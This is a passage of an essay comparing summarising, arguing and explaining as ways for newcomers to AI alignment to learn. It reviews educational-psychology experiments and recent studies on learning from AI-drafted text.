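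An experiment can sometimes take the place of a published critic. Nanda advises beginners to spend ten hours on a piece of research, write a blog post about it and see what they learn from the criticism. This works for a claim that a small experiment could refute, but it helps much less with claims about systems that don't exist yet. Broad questions, such as whether AI threatens humanity's survival, have plenty of published disagreement to read, and the method seems to carry over best to these. The essay on confused fellows likewise endorses the advice more strongly for people in governance than for technical researchers, though mainly because its author has met fewer technical researchers.

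### What people found when they tried it

Many of the enthusiastic comments on Karnofsky's post come from people who were planning to try the method. One admirer had meant to try it for two years and never had. Some people have given first-hand accounts of writing to work out a view, but these accounts describe different versions of the exercise, and none measures learning.

The most detailed account is *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, written in 2022 by a data scientist in Finland with a degree in machine learning. In 2019, after giving up on a book about superintelligence, she announced at a discussion group that she would worry about people misusing AI instead, since that danger already existed. It seemed an intelligent position, and she doesn't think anyone questioned it. This was a bold early hypothesis of the kind Karnofsky recommends, but nothing followed it. She later saw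 that her argument was flawed because the danger of misuse doesn't rule out other dangers.

In 2021 she decided to read until she understood why others were worried. She finished that book and another, posted a summary of each with her reactions, and took an introductory course. She learned to take part in discussions, but felt she was doing so as a version of herself that AI safety enthusiasts would like, and she still had no coherent view. Finally she began writing to find out what was stopping her. She realised that she couldn't see why other people found the arguments convincing, and that she had been afraid of concluding that AI risk didn't matter. She called the writing very useful. Like the reading, it didn't give her a view on AI safety, but it did help her identify the obstacle.

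*Reflections on InkHaven* describes a programme that required a blog post every day for a month. The writer already had strong views on AI risk, hoped to write down most of their core thinking about it, and managed perhaps 10 to 20%. Writing still showed them where they were confused, and they became much faster at it. But they often found it hard to decide what to write about, and sometimes lost track of what earlier posts had said. Posting daily leaves little time to go back and challenge earlier claims, which is how Karnofsky seems to do most of his learning.

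Other people have tried to make the method less lonely. Jordan proposed a group that would follow Karnofsky's steps for four weeks, with a weekly call, but expected it to suit people who already had in-depth knowledge. *Learning by writing in groups* describes a Swarthmore College course in which eleven students studied how to choose between the world's problems. Each week they read for about three hours and wrote a one- or two-page response of their own. In a two-hour class, they spent the first hour commenting on each other's drafts and the second talking in pairs with the people whose drafts had interested them most. The two students who wrote the account say this kind of arrangement worked for them, since they had both seen the value of writing long before they made a habit of it. They don't compare it with a class that only read, or one that wrote summaries.

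A commenter there spent four weeks trying to follow Karnofsky's tips alone and badly missed having other people to give feedback, hold them to the plan and tell them what to expect. This fits the method's main weakness for beginners, which is that Karnofsky waits to ask for comments until he can't easily find more faults in his draft. Beginners may reach that point quickly because they notice fewer faults, so they should probably show someone their first bad draft.

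## Which teaches more in controlled experiments, summarising or arguing?

Karnofsky's case for arguing early rests on his own experience. Educational psychologists have run experiments that come closer to a fair comparison. Typically, all the students read the same documents, then some write a summary and others write an argument. The experimenters analyse the essays and test what each group understood. In experiments on history, students who wrote arguments usually did better, but in experiments on climate change, students who knew little about the subject did better when they summarised.

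### Remembering a text and understanding its subject

Someone can remember most of a text and still not understand what it describes. Wiley, Jaeger and Griffin (2018) review research on how readers understand texts in *Effects of Instructional Conditions on Comprehension from Multiple Sources*. Readers remember the exact words only briefly. They also form a "textbase", a record of the ideas in each sentence, and try to form a "situation model", which connects those ideas to each other and to what the reader already knows. With several documents, readers also have to keep track of who wrote what and where the writers disagree, and combine information that no single document brings together.

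For example, someone with a good textbase for the ELK report can repeat its definition of the human simulator. If they also have a good situation model, they can work out the simulator's answer to a question about a kind of theft the report never mentions.

Voss and Wiley (1997), in *Developing Understanding While Writing Essays in History*, use "learning" to mean recalling a text and "understanding" to mean relating its parts to each other or to outside knowledge. Experimenters can test memory by asking students to recall a text or recognise information from it. To test understanding, they use inference questions, about statements that follow from the documents but appear in none of them, and analogy questions, in which students have to recognise the same underlying principle in a different event.

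Yes-or-no questions need a correction for guessing. Maier and Richter (2015), in *Effects of Text-Belief Consistency and Reading Task on the Strategic Validation*, show students a statement and ask whether it matches the situation in the texts. Some of the statements are valid inferences. Others, known as distracters, are on the same subject but don't follow from the texts. A student who always answered yes would accept every valid inference, so Maier and Richter convert each share of yes answers into a z-score, its position on a standard bell curve, and subtract one from the other:

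understanding = z(share of inferences accepted) − z(share of distracters accepted).

Each text comes with eight inferences and eight distracters. A student who accepts six of the inferences and two of the distracters scores 0.674 − (−0.674), or about 1.35, while one who accepts six of each scores zero.

The essays provide separate evidence. Wiley and Voss, who did some of the earliest experiments, sort the sentences into three types. Borrowed sentences copy or paraphrase the documents, and added sentences contain only new information. Transformed sentences combine information from the documents with a new claim, or combine two pieces of information that the documents gave separately. They also count connections, especially statements that one thing caused another. According to Wiley and colleagues, students who do well on comprehension tests tend to write essays with fewer borrowed sentences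 and more causal connections.

Counting the connections in a student's writing doesn't show whether they are right. *Reading and Writing Activities that Promote Understanding* (2019), a brief for teachers on Voss and Wiley's work, quotes part of a student's argument as an example of deeper understanding. The student blames the fall in Ireland's population between 1846 and 1850 on the famine, migration and Catholic emancipation, which had cost many people the vote, and adds that people had little say in government. This connects several parts of the reading. But Parliament had granted emancipation in 1829, and losing the vote doesn't reduce the population.

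### Arguments about the Irish famine

In *The Effects of 'Playing Historian' on Learning in History* (1996), Wiley and Voss gave undergraduates either a textbook chapter about Ireland between 1800 and 1850 or the same information as separate sources. The students then wrote a history, a narrative or an argument about why the population had changed so much in the late 1840s. Those who wrote arguments from separate sources learned the material at least as well as any other group and understood it best, especially the causes of events.

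Wiley and Voss added summaries to the comparison in *Constructing Arguments from Multiple Sources* (1999). Eldridge describes the design in *For Understanding, Some Writing Tasks Are Better than Others* (2014). The experimenters told one group of students to act as historians and write a narrative about what had changed Ireland's population. The other three groups got the same instruction, but with "narrative" replaced by "summary", "explanation" or "argument". Half the students in each group read a textbook chapter, and the other half read several sources on a website.

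| What Wiley and Voss measured | Students who did best |
|---|---|
| Recognising information from the reading | Those who wrote narratives or summaries from the textbook chapter |
| Recognising valid inferences | Those who read several sources, compared with those who read the chapter |
| Identifying underlying principles and root causes | Those who argued from several sources, the only ones to do so consistently |
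| Transforming and connecting information in the essay | Those who wrote arguments, especially from several sources |

If the only test had been recognition, summarising a textbook would have looked like one of the best ways to learn. According to Eldridge, Wiley and Voss suggest that multiple-choice tests and short factual quizzes may be biased against students who understand the material more deeply. For someone who wants to do research, understanding root causes probably matters more than recognising sentences, since a researcher can look the sentences up.

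Arguing wasn't enough by itself. Students who argued from the textbook chapter didn't consistently identify the underlying principles, although the chapter contained the same information. In related work, Voss and Wiley made separate sources from a textbook text by cutting it into eight segments and presenting them in random order. Students who read the segments had to work out for themselves how the facts fitted together, because the segments didn't come in an order they could follow, as a chapter does.

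In another experiment, Wiley and Voss presented the information as an argument, and the students who wrote arguments still did better. If seeing the evidence in that form explained their advantage, the other groups should have benefited too. Students seem to have gained from constructing an argument themselves.

The explanation group is the most relevant to distillation, which involves more explaining than a school summary does. Students who wrote explanations made more causal connections than those who wrote narratives or summaries, but fewer than those who wrote arguments. Eldridge reports two possible reasons. Writing an argument may be more personal, so the writer has to work out an opinion and present it to others. The writer also has to justify that opinion, which means comparing the evidence in the sources. Neither reason rules out getting the same benefit from writing a demanding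 explanation. A student asked for "an explanation" may not realise how many connections a good one contains.

Jaeger, Griffin, Britt and Wiley tested something close to this in 2015, in an experiment that Wiley and colleagues review. All the middle-school students wrote essays explaining why recent global temperatures differed from those of the past. Half of them first had a short lesson, using an unrelated topic, on how good scientific explanations link several causes. These students included more of the important causes in their essays, connected them better and did better on a comprehension test. The experiment didn't include an argument group, so it can't show whether students who are taught to explain well would learn as much as students who argue.

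Other researchers have found benefits from arguing about the eruption of Mount St Helens and the separation of Panama from Colombia. Many of them compared arguments with narratives or descriptions, though, so their results are less relevant to the choice between arguing and summarising. Le Bigot and Rouet compared those two tasks in 2007, using documents about social influence, and the students who argued wrote better essays.

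Cerdán and Vidal-Abarca gave undergraduates documents about bacterial resistance. Some students answered an essay question that required them to connect the texts, while others answered short questions about each text separately. The essay writers understood the content better, although neither task involved arguing. Arguing may therefore help largely because it makes people connect what they have read, which they also have to do when they explain one idea using several papers.

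### When summaries worked better

Bråten, Strømsø and colleagues (2010), in *Summary versus argument tasks when working with multiple documents*, had undergraduates read five documents about climate change, answer comprehension questions and write either a summary or an argument. In their first experiment, the students who had read in order to summarise understood and integrated the documents better than those who had read in order to argue. In the famine experiments, by contrast, arguing had seemed to encourage integration.

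Both groups had to imagine writing a short report for other students about the causes of climate change and its possible effects on life on Earth. One group had to summarise these causes and effects, and the other had to give and justify a personal opinion about them. Because the summary task had an imagined audience, it was more like a distillation than most school summaries.

In their second experiment, the researchers looked at students' prior knowledge of the topic. Only students with high prior knowledge could benefit from the argument task. It seemed to hinder the others more than it helped them.

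An average over all students can hide this pattern. Suppose, with invented scores, that students who know little get 12 points after summarising and 9 after arguing, while those who know a lot get 14 and 16. If *h* is the share of students who know a lot, the average advantage of arguing is

2*h* − 3(1 − *h*) = 5*h* − 3.

This is positive only when more than 60% of the students know a lot. Two research teams could use the same documents and tasks and report opposite results because they recruited different students.

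The account of argument writing in *Learning About Plate Tectonics Through Argument-Writing* (Klein and Samuels, 2010) suggests why prior knowledge might matter. A writer selects information from a document, considers whether it supports their claim, and changes the claim if it doesn't. Beginners have to do this while still working out what each document means. When they write a summary, they can concentrate on understanding the evidence and decide later what it supports.

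But prior knowledge probably doesn't fully explain why the experiments had conflicting results. Most of the American undergraduates in the famine studies probably knew little about Irish population history, and arguing helped them anyway. Perhaps people can follow a historical account of hunger and migration with ordinary knowledge, but need to understand some of the science first to follow documents on climate change. If so, technical work on alignment is closer to the climate documents.

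Beliefs about knowledge seem to matter too. In a 2009 study by Bråten and Strømsø, undergraduates worked with texts on climate change. Only students who thought knowledge of the subject was tentative learned more from arguing than from summarising. Maier and Richter report that, overall, the summary and argument groups in this study reached an equally integrated understanding, and both did better than students who had read only for general understanding. Gil, Bråten, Vidal-Abarca and Strømsø, who also wrote the study of prior knowledge, found in another 2010 paper that students with naive beliefs about knowledge learned less from the opinion task than from the summary. Someone who thinks one of the documents must contain the right answer may see an argument task as a search for that document.

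Teaching people to argue can help. Klein and Samuels studied 60 students aged about 12 to 14 in three classes. For at least four months, two of the teachers taught argument writing by having their classes analyse model texts, write together and then write alone. All three classes later read documents about whether the continents drift and wrote an argument on the question. The students taught to argue did better on a combination of measures that included what they learned about the science. The lessons had the strongest effect on their knowledge of what an argument should contain. With only one comparison class, a difference between teachers could explain some of the result, but the result fits the idea that an argument task works poorly for people who don't yet know how to argue.

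Summarising doesn't always help either. McNamara, Watanabe and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 295 participants to summarise or reread five texts about sun exposure and radiation. Everyone then wrote an essay meant to integrate the texts, and those who had summarised got lower marks. Participants who wrote better summaries also tended to write better essays, but perhaps only because good writers did both tasks well. If the summarisers took the texts one at a time, they may have focused on each text's main points and paid less attention to how the texts fitted together. No group was asked to argue while reading, so the experiment isn't evidence that arguing teaches more.

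Haverkamp, Bråten and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of media multitasking on the processing and comprehension of multiple documents*, found that using other media while reading made participants' comprehension worse. Summarising the main idea of each paragraph reduced this effect compared with rereading the paragraph. Perhaps a summary is most useful when the reader would otherwise have missed the main points.

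### Personal opinions and evidence

Wiley and colleagues try to reconcile the conflicting results. They conclude that argument tasks generally lead to deeper understanding than tasks that ask students only to describe or summarise. But argument tasks can do worse when students are young, read poorly, know little about the topic or have naive beliefs about knowledge, or when the instruction encourages them to discuss their own opinions.

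In an experiment that Stahl and four colleagues published in 1996, students on advanced high-school courses read documents about the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, which drew the United States further into the Vietnam War. Some were asked to describe the incident and the resolution that followed, and others to give their opinions of it. Neither group combined information from the different documents. The students who described the incident stayed very close to the texts and relied mainly on one of them. Those who gave opinions generalised and passed judgement without using the documents as support.

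Small changes in the wording of a question can also affect the quality of essays when everyone has to write an argument. In a 2014 experiment, high-school and college students wrote better essays about the factors that contributed to the Panamanian revolution than about how far Theodore Roosevelt and his administration were responsible for it. Students could learn from the documents what the Americans had done, but assigning responsibility also required a moral judgement.

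Even an extra document can have this effect. Blaum and colleagues asked middle-school students to explain recent changes in global temperature and gave some of them a document about proposed energy regulations. All the students had the same instruction, but those who got the document included fewer of the central scientific ideas and fewer causal connections in their essays. Wiley and colleagues think such a document leads students to argue about what society should do instead of explaining what is happening.

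They support the distinction with a well-known 1979 experiment on capital punishment. After reading texts that conflicted with their views, people became more extreme about whether the law should allow executions, but moved towards the texts on the factual question of whether executions deter crime. If people respond this differently to evidence on factual and policy questions, a vague request for an opinion could easily turn a factual exercise into a defence of the writer's values.

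This explanation fits the Vietnam essays better than the climate experiments. Bråten and colleagues asked for opinions about the causes and effects of climate change, and Wiley and colleagues treat such questions as fundamentally different from policy questions. Students with little knowledge still did worse. Perhaps the words "personal opinion" alone drew them away from the documents, or perhaps they didn't know enough to argue well under any instruction. To find out, experimenters would need to give beginners the same documents and ask some for a summary, some for their opinion and some for an argument from the evidence.

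Asking for an opinion doesn't always do harm, either. In a study by Naumann, Wechsung and Krems, students told to form an opinion about a controversy over Panama wrote better essays than students who described the events. The effect seems to depend on whether the writer has to support the opinion from the sources.

In a 2014 study, Stadtler, Scharrer, Skodzik and Bromme gave undergraduates nine texts about a medical controversy. Students assigned to write an argument first had to compare the different authors' positions and the arguments for each, then give and justify their own view. Students assigned to write a summary had to give a clear overview of the texts' essential contents. Those who wrote arguments covered the controversy in a more balanced way. Maier and Richter add that those who wrote summaries gave a one-sided account and failed to report the conflicts.

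The experimenters told only the argument group to compare the positions, so a summary task that asked for the same comparison might have produced equally balanced essays. The essays also may not show everything the students understood. Still, the two-part instruction seems sensible for a beginner. Having to write an overview makes it harder to state an opinion without reading the documents, and having to take a position makes it harder to only copy out each author's main points.

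### Reading the other side

Maier and Richter suggest that the results also conflict because researchers hadn't taken account of what readers already believed. They gave 39 undergraduates two texts about whether radiation from mobile phones is a health risk, one arguing that it is and one that it isn't. Half the students were told to form a justified point of view and evaluate the arguments critically. The other half were told to memorise as many facts as possible, which the experimenters called a summary task, and neither group wrote an essay.

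The summary group spent about 13.7 minutes on the text they agreed with and 10.7 on the other. The argument group spent almost equal time on each, with 11.7 minutes on the text they agreed with and 12.1 on the other. Maier and Richter also used what students said aloud while reading to judge how often they checked claims against other information or what they already knew. The argument group did this more with the text they disagreed with, while the summary group showed no reliable difference.

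Students who did one standard deviation more of this checking in the opposing text understood that text 0.32 standard deviations better on average, but understood the text on their own side 0.42 standard deviations less well. Maier and Richter think students may not have been able to keep up the same effort for both. So an argument task may change what people learn without making them learn more in total. Their sample was small for an analysis with this many steps, and the link between the argument task and a more even division of time was significant only on a one-sided test.

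These results suggest that planning to defend a view can make people read the other side more carefully, but it may not make them write about it more fairly. Karimi (2023), in *Text-belief consistency effect in L2 students' integrated written representations*, studied people writing in a second language about conflicting texts. Their writing favoured their prior beliefs. The arguments seemed less balanced than the summaries, though the differences weren't significant.

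Karimi measured what people wrote, while Maier and Richter measured how they read. An argument can reasonably give more space to the side it defends, so an unbalanced essay doesn't prove that its author ignored the opposing evidence. But a learner who did ignore it may not notice if they read only their own finished argument. Writing out the strongest opposing case separately, as Karnofsky does when he switches sides, would give them a way to check.

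### Learning per hour

For a newcomer with limited time, the better exercise is the one that teaches more per hour. Wiley and colleagues' review compares essays and test scores but not how long the tasks took. Suppose writing a summary raises a student's score by 10 points in two hours, and writing an argument raises it by 12 points in three. The argument produces the larger gain, but the student improves by 4 points an hour, compared with 5 for the summary.

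Maier and Richter did control and report reading time. Everyone had a limit of 35 minutes. The argument group used a little under 24 minutes and the summary group about 24 and a half, which wasn't a significant difference. So in this experiment, longer overall reading time doesn't explain why the argument group read the opposing text more carefully. But the students wrote no essays, and the two tasks might differ most in the writing, which took up much of the time for both Karnofsky and the distiller of Wentworth's post.

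To settle the question of speed, experimenters could give both groups the same number of hours for reading and writing, or set no limit and record how long they take. The two designs would test slightly different things. Students writing arguments might do worse under a fixed limit because they had to stop before revising. If there were no limit, some of the advantage of arguing might come from the extra work people put into defending a view.

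### From student essays to alignment research

The experiments that directly compare summarising with arguing mostly last hours, and they test whether students have understood documents that someone else chose. In alignment, choosing what to read is a large part of the work, because a newcomer has to decide which of many forum posts and papers deserve attention. Wiley and colleagues review a 2011 experiment in which students wrote essays about volcanic eruptions. Students who received some unreliable sources wrote essays with more misconceptions than those who received only reliable ones. A beginner in alignment who relies on whatever they happen to find could have the same trouble, whether they are arguing or explaining.

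The summary tasks also leave out much of what a distiller does. Nobody in these experiments had to invent an example like the table of restaurants and reviews, or send the author a draft and learn that they had misunderstood. Distillations of that kind require many transformed sentences, which are associated with good test results, while those that only shorten their source consist largely of borrowed sentences. The experiments are therefore more relevant to the thin distillations Wentworth complained about than to the ones he had asked for. Studies of people who explain material to others come closer to his idea of a distiller's work.

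Many distillations also explain a single report, much as the students in the weaker famine groups worked from a single chapter. Someone who argues against the ELK report after reading nothing else has a single source too. They might learn more by reading a few contest entries and the counterexamples to them, whether they plan to explain the dispute or take a side. This extrapolates from history essays, but it takes little effort to try.

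The experiments most directly suggest that beginners should choose a question that documents can help answer. "Is AI safety the most important problem to work on?", the subject of Nanda's one-hour exercise, depends partly on values and on comparisons with every other problem. It may still be a good question for someone choosing a career. A narrower question would probably work better for learning technical material, such as whether Marks's penalty for discontinuous answers rules out the human simulator. A beginner could follow Stadtler and colleagues' two-part instruction by setting out the proposal and the objection about a predictor that stores sentences, then saying whether the objection succeeds and why.

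It is harder to say how much someone should know before trying this. Bråten and colleagues' students had high or low prior knowledge compared with other undergraduates, which doesn't give a threshold for an engineer or mathematician new to alignment. Such a person may read technical papers well but know very little about the particular dispute. If they can't explain the competing positions, the climate results are a reason to start with a summary.

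Arguing from supplied documents is also much easier than doing new research. The students who wrote about Ireland could find the main causes in their reading, and the experimenters knew what a good answer looked like. None of the tests measures whether a student can come up with an objection that nobody has published, like the one that defeated Marks's contest entry, or a proposal that merits serious criticism.

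## Does explaining teach the explainer, and does it still when an AI drafts the text?

Distillers have to explain an idea as well as summarise it. Psychologists have studied explaining as a way to learn in its own right, and their results depend a good deal on whether people explain to themselves or others and whether they speak or write.

Most of these studies report an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 means the average person in the better group outscores about 69% of the other group. An effect size is hard to interpret unless we know what the other group did, because explaining will look more useful when compared with no extra activity than with another good way of studying.

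### Explaining to oneself

In one typical experiment, Lin and Atkinson had college students learn about the cardiovascular system from pictures and animations. After each one, some students had to answer an open question, such as how the blood vessels work, while others got an empty box for notes. The students who explained did better on a multiple-choice test. Psychologists call this self-explanation because it has no audience.

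*Inducing Self-Explanation* (Bisra, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 69 results from 64 reports and found an average effect of 0.55. Bisra's doctoral thesis, *Inducing self-explanation* (2020), contains the same analysis and breaks the average down.

| Comparison | Number of results | Effect of self-explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The other group got no additional explanation | 41 | 0.67 |
| The other group got a ready-made explanation | 6 | 0.35 |
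| The other group used another study technique | 7 | 0.30 |
| Self-explainers took longer than the other group | 16 | 0.72 |
| Both groups took equally long | 5 | 0.41 |

The second row matters most for the question about AI. Its 0.35 suggests that self-explanation does more than add information the text left out. If that were all it did, a ready-made explanation should work just as well, and better whenever the learner would have got something wrong. But the 0.35 comes from only six results, and individual studies disagree. In one, learners drew better inferences when the experimenters supplied the explanation.

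Extra time could account for part of the benefit. In a 1994 experiment by Chi and colleagues, 13- and 14-year-olds who explained each line of a text on the circulatory system learned more than those who read each line twice, but they also spent about an hour longer on it. Most studies didn't report how long each group took. The effect remains in the five results where both groups spent equal time, and the gap between 0.72 and 0.41 could be chance.

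The benefit may also fade. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017) found small to moderate improvements on tests taken straight afterwards, but much less evidence that the benefit lasts or appears in ordinary classrooms.

Bisra and colleagues left out studies in which people explained ideas to someone else. Their results therefore support explaining an idea in private notes, but aren't direct evidence about writing for readers.

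### Explaining to somebody else

Preparing to teach might help people learn even if the lesson never takes place. Kobayashi (2019), in *Learning by Preparing‐to‐Teach and Teaching*, combined 28 studies to separate the effect of preparing from the effect of teaching. Compared with only studying, preparing to teach had an effect size of 0.35, and preparing and then teaching had an effect size of 0.56. The difference suggests that teaching added about 0.2, but this is a rough estimate because the two figures may come from different studies.

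Kobayashi (2024), in *Interactive Learning Effects of Preparing to Teach and Teaching*, found an even larger role for preparation. Across 39 studies, teaching after studying had an average effect of 0.27. The effect was 0.48 for students who had studied in order to teach and −0.02 for those who hadn't expected to teach. Someone who wants to learn from distilling should therefore probably decide before reading a report that they will distil it.

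Many teaching studies involve a live student who can ask questions, whereas a distiller makes something for people to read later. *Do students learn what they teach when generating teaching materials for others?* (Ribosa and Duran, 2022) combined experiments in which students made videos, texts, test questions or games for others to learn from, and in many of them the materials were for later use, as in distillation. The average effect over 62 comparisons was only 0.17, and students who made texts learned considerably less than those who made visual or audio-visual materials. Students without access to the source while working learned more than those with full access, which supports putting the source aside while drafting.

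Kobayashi (2023), in *Learning by creating teaching materials*, urges great caution with the 0.17 figure. Some of the students may not have known that anyone would learn from what they made. In other comparisons, both groups studied in order to teach but only one made the materials, so the results leave out whatever both groups gained from preparing. The true benefit of the whole process could be larger, but combining such different comparisons makes it hard to say by how much.

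### Explaining in writing

*Gaining from explaining* (Hoogerheide, Deijkers and colleagues, 2016) tested whether writing an explanation works as well as recording one. Students read a text of about 1,900 words on how to judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises. For example, "if this is an apple, then it is a fruit" and "this is a fruit" don't imply that it is an apple. People often accept invalid arguments like this one when they already believe the conclusion.

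In the first experiment, 123 students read the text for 12 minutes. They then spent eight minutes either rereading it or writing an explanation by hand for a complete novice. The rereaders first filled in a table from memory, so that they too had to recall something. All groups scored about 16 out of 56 on average, although the writers reported working harder. The experimenters had planned a second test a week later, but too few students came because of a scheduling error.

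The second experiment compared rereading, typing an explanation and explaining to a webcam. Each took six minutes, and the 129 students worked alone in cubicles.

| Activity after the first reading | Average test score, out of 56 | Effort, from 1 to 9 | Felt they had enough time, from 1 to 9 | Words such as "you" and "we" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading | 22.0 | 2.9 | 6.7 | No explanation |
| Explaining in writing | 23.5 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 2.2% |
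| Explaining on video | 25.3 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 5.4% |

The scores average an immediate test and a later one. Explaining on video had an effect of 0.43 compared with rereading, while writing had an effect of 0.19, which wasn't statistically significant. The difference between video and writing wasn't significant either, so these results don't establish that video works and writing doesn't, though the paper's full title comes close to that claim.

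The experiment was also too small to show whether writing has no benefit or a small benefit like the one Ribosa and Duran found. By a common rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting an effect *d* requires about 16/*d*² people in each group, or about 440 for an effect of 0.19. Hoogerheide and colleagues had about 40 in each group for this analysis.

The writers felt very short of time, as the table shows, and people can say much more in six minutes than they can type. Hoogerheide and colleagues didn't give the writers longer, because any gain might then have come from the extra study time. The comparison is fair for someone choosing how to spend an afternoon, but it doesn't show what a person learns from writing a distillation over three days, with their own examples and several drafts.

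Hoogerheide and colleagues think a camera makes the audience feel more real, so speakers keep checking whether a listener would understand. The speakers' more frequent use of "you" and "we" fits this explanation. But an experiment described on the website Learning & the Brain suggests that a stronger sense of audience doesn't always help. Students who taught a lesson to a camera gave more thorough explanations than students who taught live people, and remembered more an hour later.

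Lachner, Jacob and Hoogerheide (2021), in *Learning by writing explanations*, compared writing for a reader with writing for oneself. In their first experiment, neither kind of explanation helped the 147 participants, who knew almost nothing about the medical topic. In the second, 50 trainee teachers read four texts of about 17 pages each as homework for a course. They explained one text in writing to themselves and another to an invented student who couldn't get a place on the course. They recalled a third text in writing and did nothing further with the fourth.

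On questions that required them to apply what they had read, the trainees scored 62% after explaining to themselves, 47% after writing to Martina, 42% after recalling the text and 47% after doing nothing extra. Scores on questions about the concepts themselves did not differ significantly. Writing for Martina may have taken attention away from the ideas, since the trainees had to work out what she knew and what she needed to hear.

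Lachner and colleagues then combined their results with earlier experiments on explaining to an imaginary student. The average effect on conceptual knowledge was 0.22 and was larger for speaking than for writing. Their follow-up review, *Learning-by-Teaching Without Audience Presence or Interaction* (2021), notes that several recent studies did not find the effect.

The evidence for writing is somewhat better. *The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020) combined 56 experiments in which schoolchildren wrote about what they were studying. On average, they learned 0.30 standard deviations more than comparison pupils who had the same amount of teaching time. The kind of writing activity made no reliable difference to the effect.

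None of this gives a beginner a strong reason to learn by writing for the public. The trainee teachers' results suggest that it is better to explain the idea to oneself first, in whatever words come to mind, and to think about readers only once the idea makes sense.

### When a model writes the first draft

In all these experiments, the learners produced the explanations themselves. A beginner can now paste the ELK report into a language model, get a passable distillation in less than a minute, and publish it without having reproduced the argument or invented an example. Beginners who expect from the start that the model will do the explaining also have less reason to read the report as if they will have to teach it, and Kobayashi found that most of the benefit came from reading that way.

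Older research on ready-made text suggests what writers would lose if an AI drafted for them. *Text Generation Benefits Learning* (Schindler and Richter, 2023) found a learning benefit (effect size 0.41) when learners had to generate part of a text's content instead of reading it, and extra time didn't explain the difference. In *Effects of learner-generated outlining and instructor-provided outlining on learning from text* (Ponce, Mayer and Méndez, 2023), learners who received a teacher's outline remembered as much as those who made their own, but their comprehension improved only about half as much. Someone who reads a model's summary may therefore be able to repeat the main points but overestimate how well they understand them.

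*Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) came closer to testing distillation. In seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants, people learned about a practical topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, from either a language model's summary or ordinary web links. They then wrote advice for someone else. Even when both groups had seen the same core facts, the people who had used a model wrote sparser, less original advice that readers were less likely to want to follow.

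The participants wrote the advice themselves, so the difference came from how they had learned about the topic. Melumad and Yun think that people who search the web have to find and combine the information themselves, while people who read a summary get it already combined. However, the experiments mainly measured the quality of the advice and how much people said they had learned, rather than testing their understanding. Gardening is also easy to read about, and someone who can't follow the ELK report at all might learn more from a summary than from giving up on the report.

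Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, studied something closer to argument writing. Over three sessions, 54 people wrote short essays on general questions like those in American college admission tests. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine, and a third had no help. After the first session, 15 of 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. Brain recordings also showed weaker connections between regions in the ChatGPT group.

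Kosmyna and colleagues released these results before peer review, and the study is small. Weaker connectivity might simply mean that the task was easier. The experiment also didn't test whether people learned about their essay's subject, which they could have done even if they forgot its wording. Only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote unaided and people who had written unaided used ChatGPT. Those who had started unaided remembered their essays better. This is the study's most useful result for a beginner, but also its least certain. It fits the idea of writing first and using a model later, but about nine people per group are too few to establish it.

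### Using a model to ask questions

A model can also leave the explaining to the learner and ask questions about it. Bisra describes earlier work on software that generates questions from a text, based on the idea that a question can prompt someone to explain a passage even if the software can't judge the answer. This is an advantage when a model might be wrong, because a poor question usually wastes only a few minutes, while an error in the model's draft can end up in the published distillation.

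The type of question seems to matter. In the self-explanation experiments, prompts to define or elaborate a concept had an effect of 0.87, while prompts for learners to explain their own planning or performance had an effect of only 0.19, which wasn't statistically significant. For the ELK report, a model might prompt the learner to explain what makes a reporter a human simulator, and what a human simulator would say if the people labelling the scenes made a mistake. These prompts will probably teach more than asking the learner how well the reading is going.

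A ready-made explanation can still be useful once the learner has tried to write one. Bisra describes an experiment by Cho and Jonassen in which self-explanations and supplied explanations worked equally well, but learners did better when they compared the two. A beginner could do the same by drafting from memory, asking a model for its explanation, and checking every disagreement against the source, because the model could be wrong.

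People who write their own arguments face a similar choice. Karnofsky learned by attacking his own drafts. A model can quickly supply ten objections, but a beginner who asks for them immediately gets no practice at finding any. Someone defending Marks's penalty for discontinuous answers could spend half an hour looking for a predictor that defeats it, then ask the model what they missed. They would still have to decide which objections succeed. The idea of trying first and then asking the model comes from experiments on explanations. I know of no reason it should fail for arguments, but it needs to be tested on them.

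Using a model for the wording, where a forum's rules allow it, is less of a threat to learning. The distiller of Wentworth's post spent about a tenth of the time understanding the mathematics. If a model had halved the time spent on everything else, understanding the mathematics would have taken up nearly a fifth of the total. But saving that time is less attractive if the distiller discovers gaps in their understanding by rewriting awkward paragraphs.

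### What human explanations and proposals are still worth

AI explanations also reduce the time a distillation saves readers. In the earlier example, a distiller spent 40 hours cutting the time needed to understand a report from 12 hours to 7, so 8 readers together saved as much time as the distiller spent. Now suppose a free AI explanation cuts the time to 8 hours. The distillation then saves each reader only one more hour, so it takes 40 readers to make up for the distiller's 40 hours.

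With these invented numbers, a thin distillation that saves readers no more time than the model does isn't worth writing for them. A distillation might still be worth writing for them if it has a better example or a correction from the original author, or if a knowledgeable person has checked it. Readers who use an explanation to avoid the original will have trouble noticing errors in the explanation, whoever wrote it.

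AI also adds to the work that needs explaining. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by one of its models. A specialist who needed a week to digest each one would take almost 14 years to finish. Even a correct proof may leave readers to work out which idea makes it work and where else they could use that idea. Models will do some of that explaining, but people will still have to choose which results deserve their attention. In Olah and Carter's terms, a field can reduce poor exposition with AI and still accumulate undigested ideas and noise.

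Writers of original proposals also face competition from AI. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published a study of automated alignment researchers, AI systems that do alignment research. They caution that any comparison with human researchers depends heavily on how much time, computing power and feedback each side gets, and on whether the task has a score that a system can keep trying to improve. Such systems are much better suited to improving a training method that researchers can test in an afternoon than to developing an argument about AI systems that don't exist yet.

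If models can produce many plausible proposals, a beginner's proposal is less likely to be useful merely as an additional idea. Finding out which proposals fail becomes more valuable, at least until models do that reliably too. Beginners can practise this on a model's proposals as well as their own, provided they look for the flaw before asking the model to find it.

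## What did contests and fellowships for each kind of writing produce?

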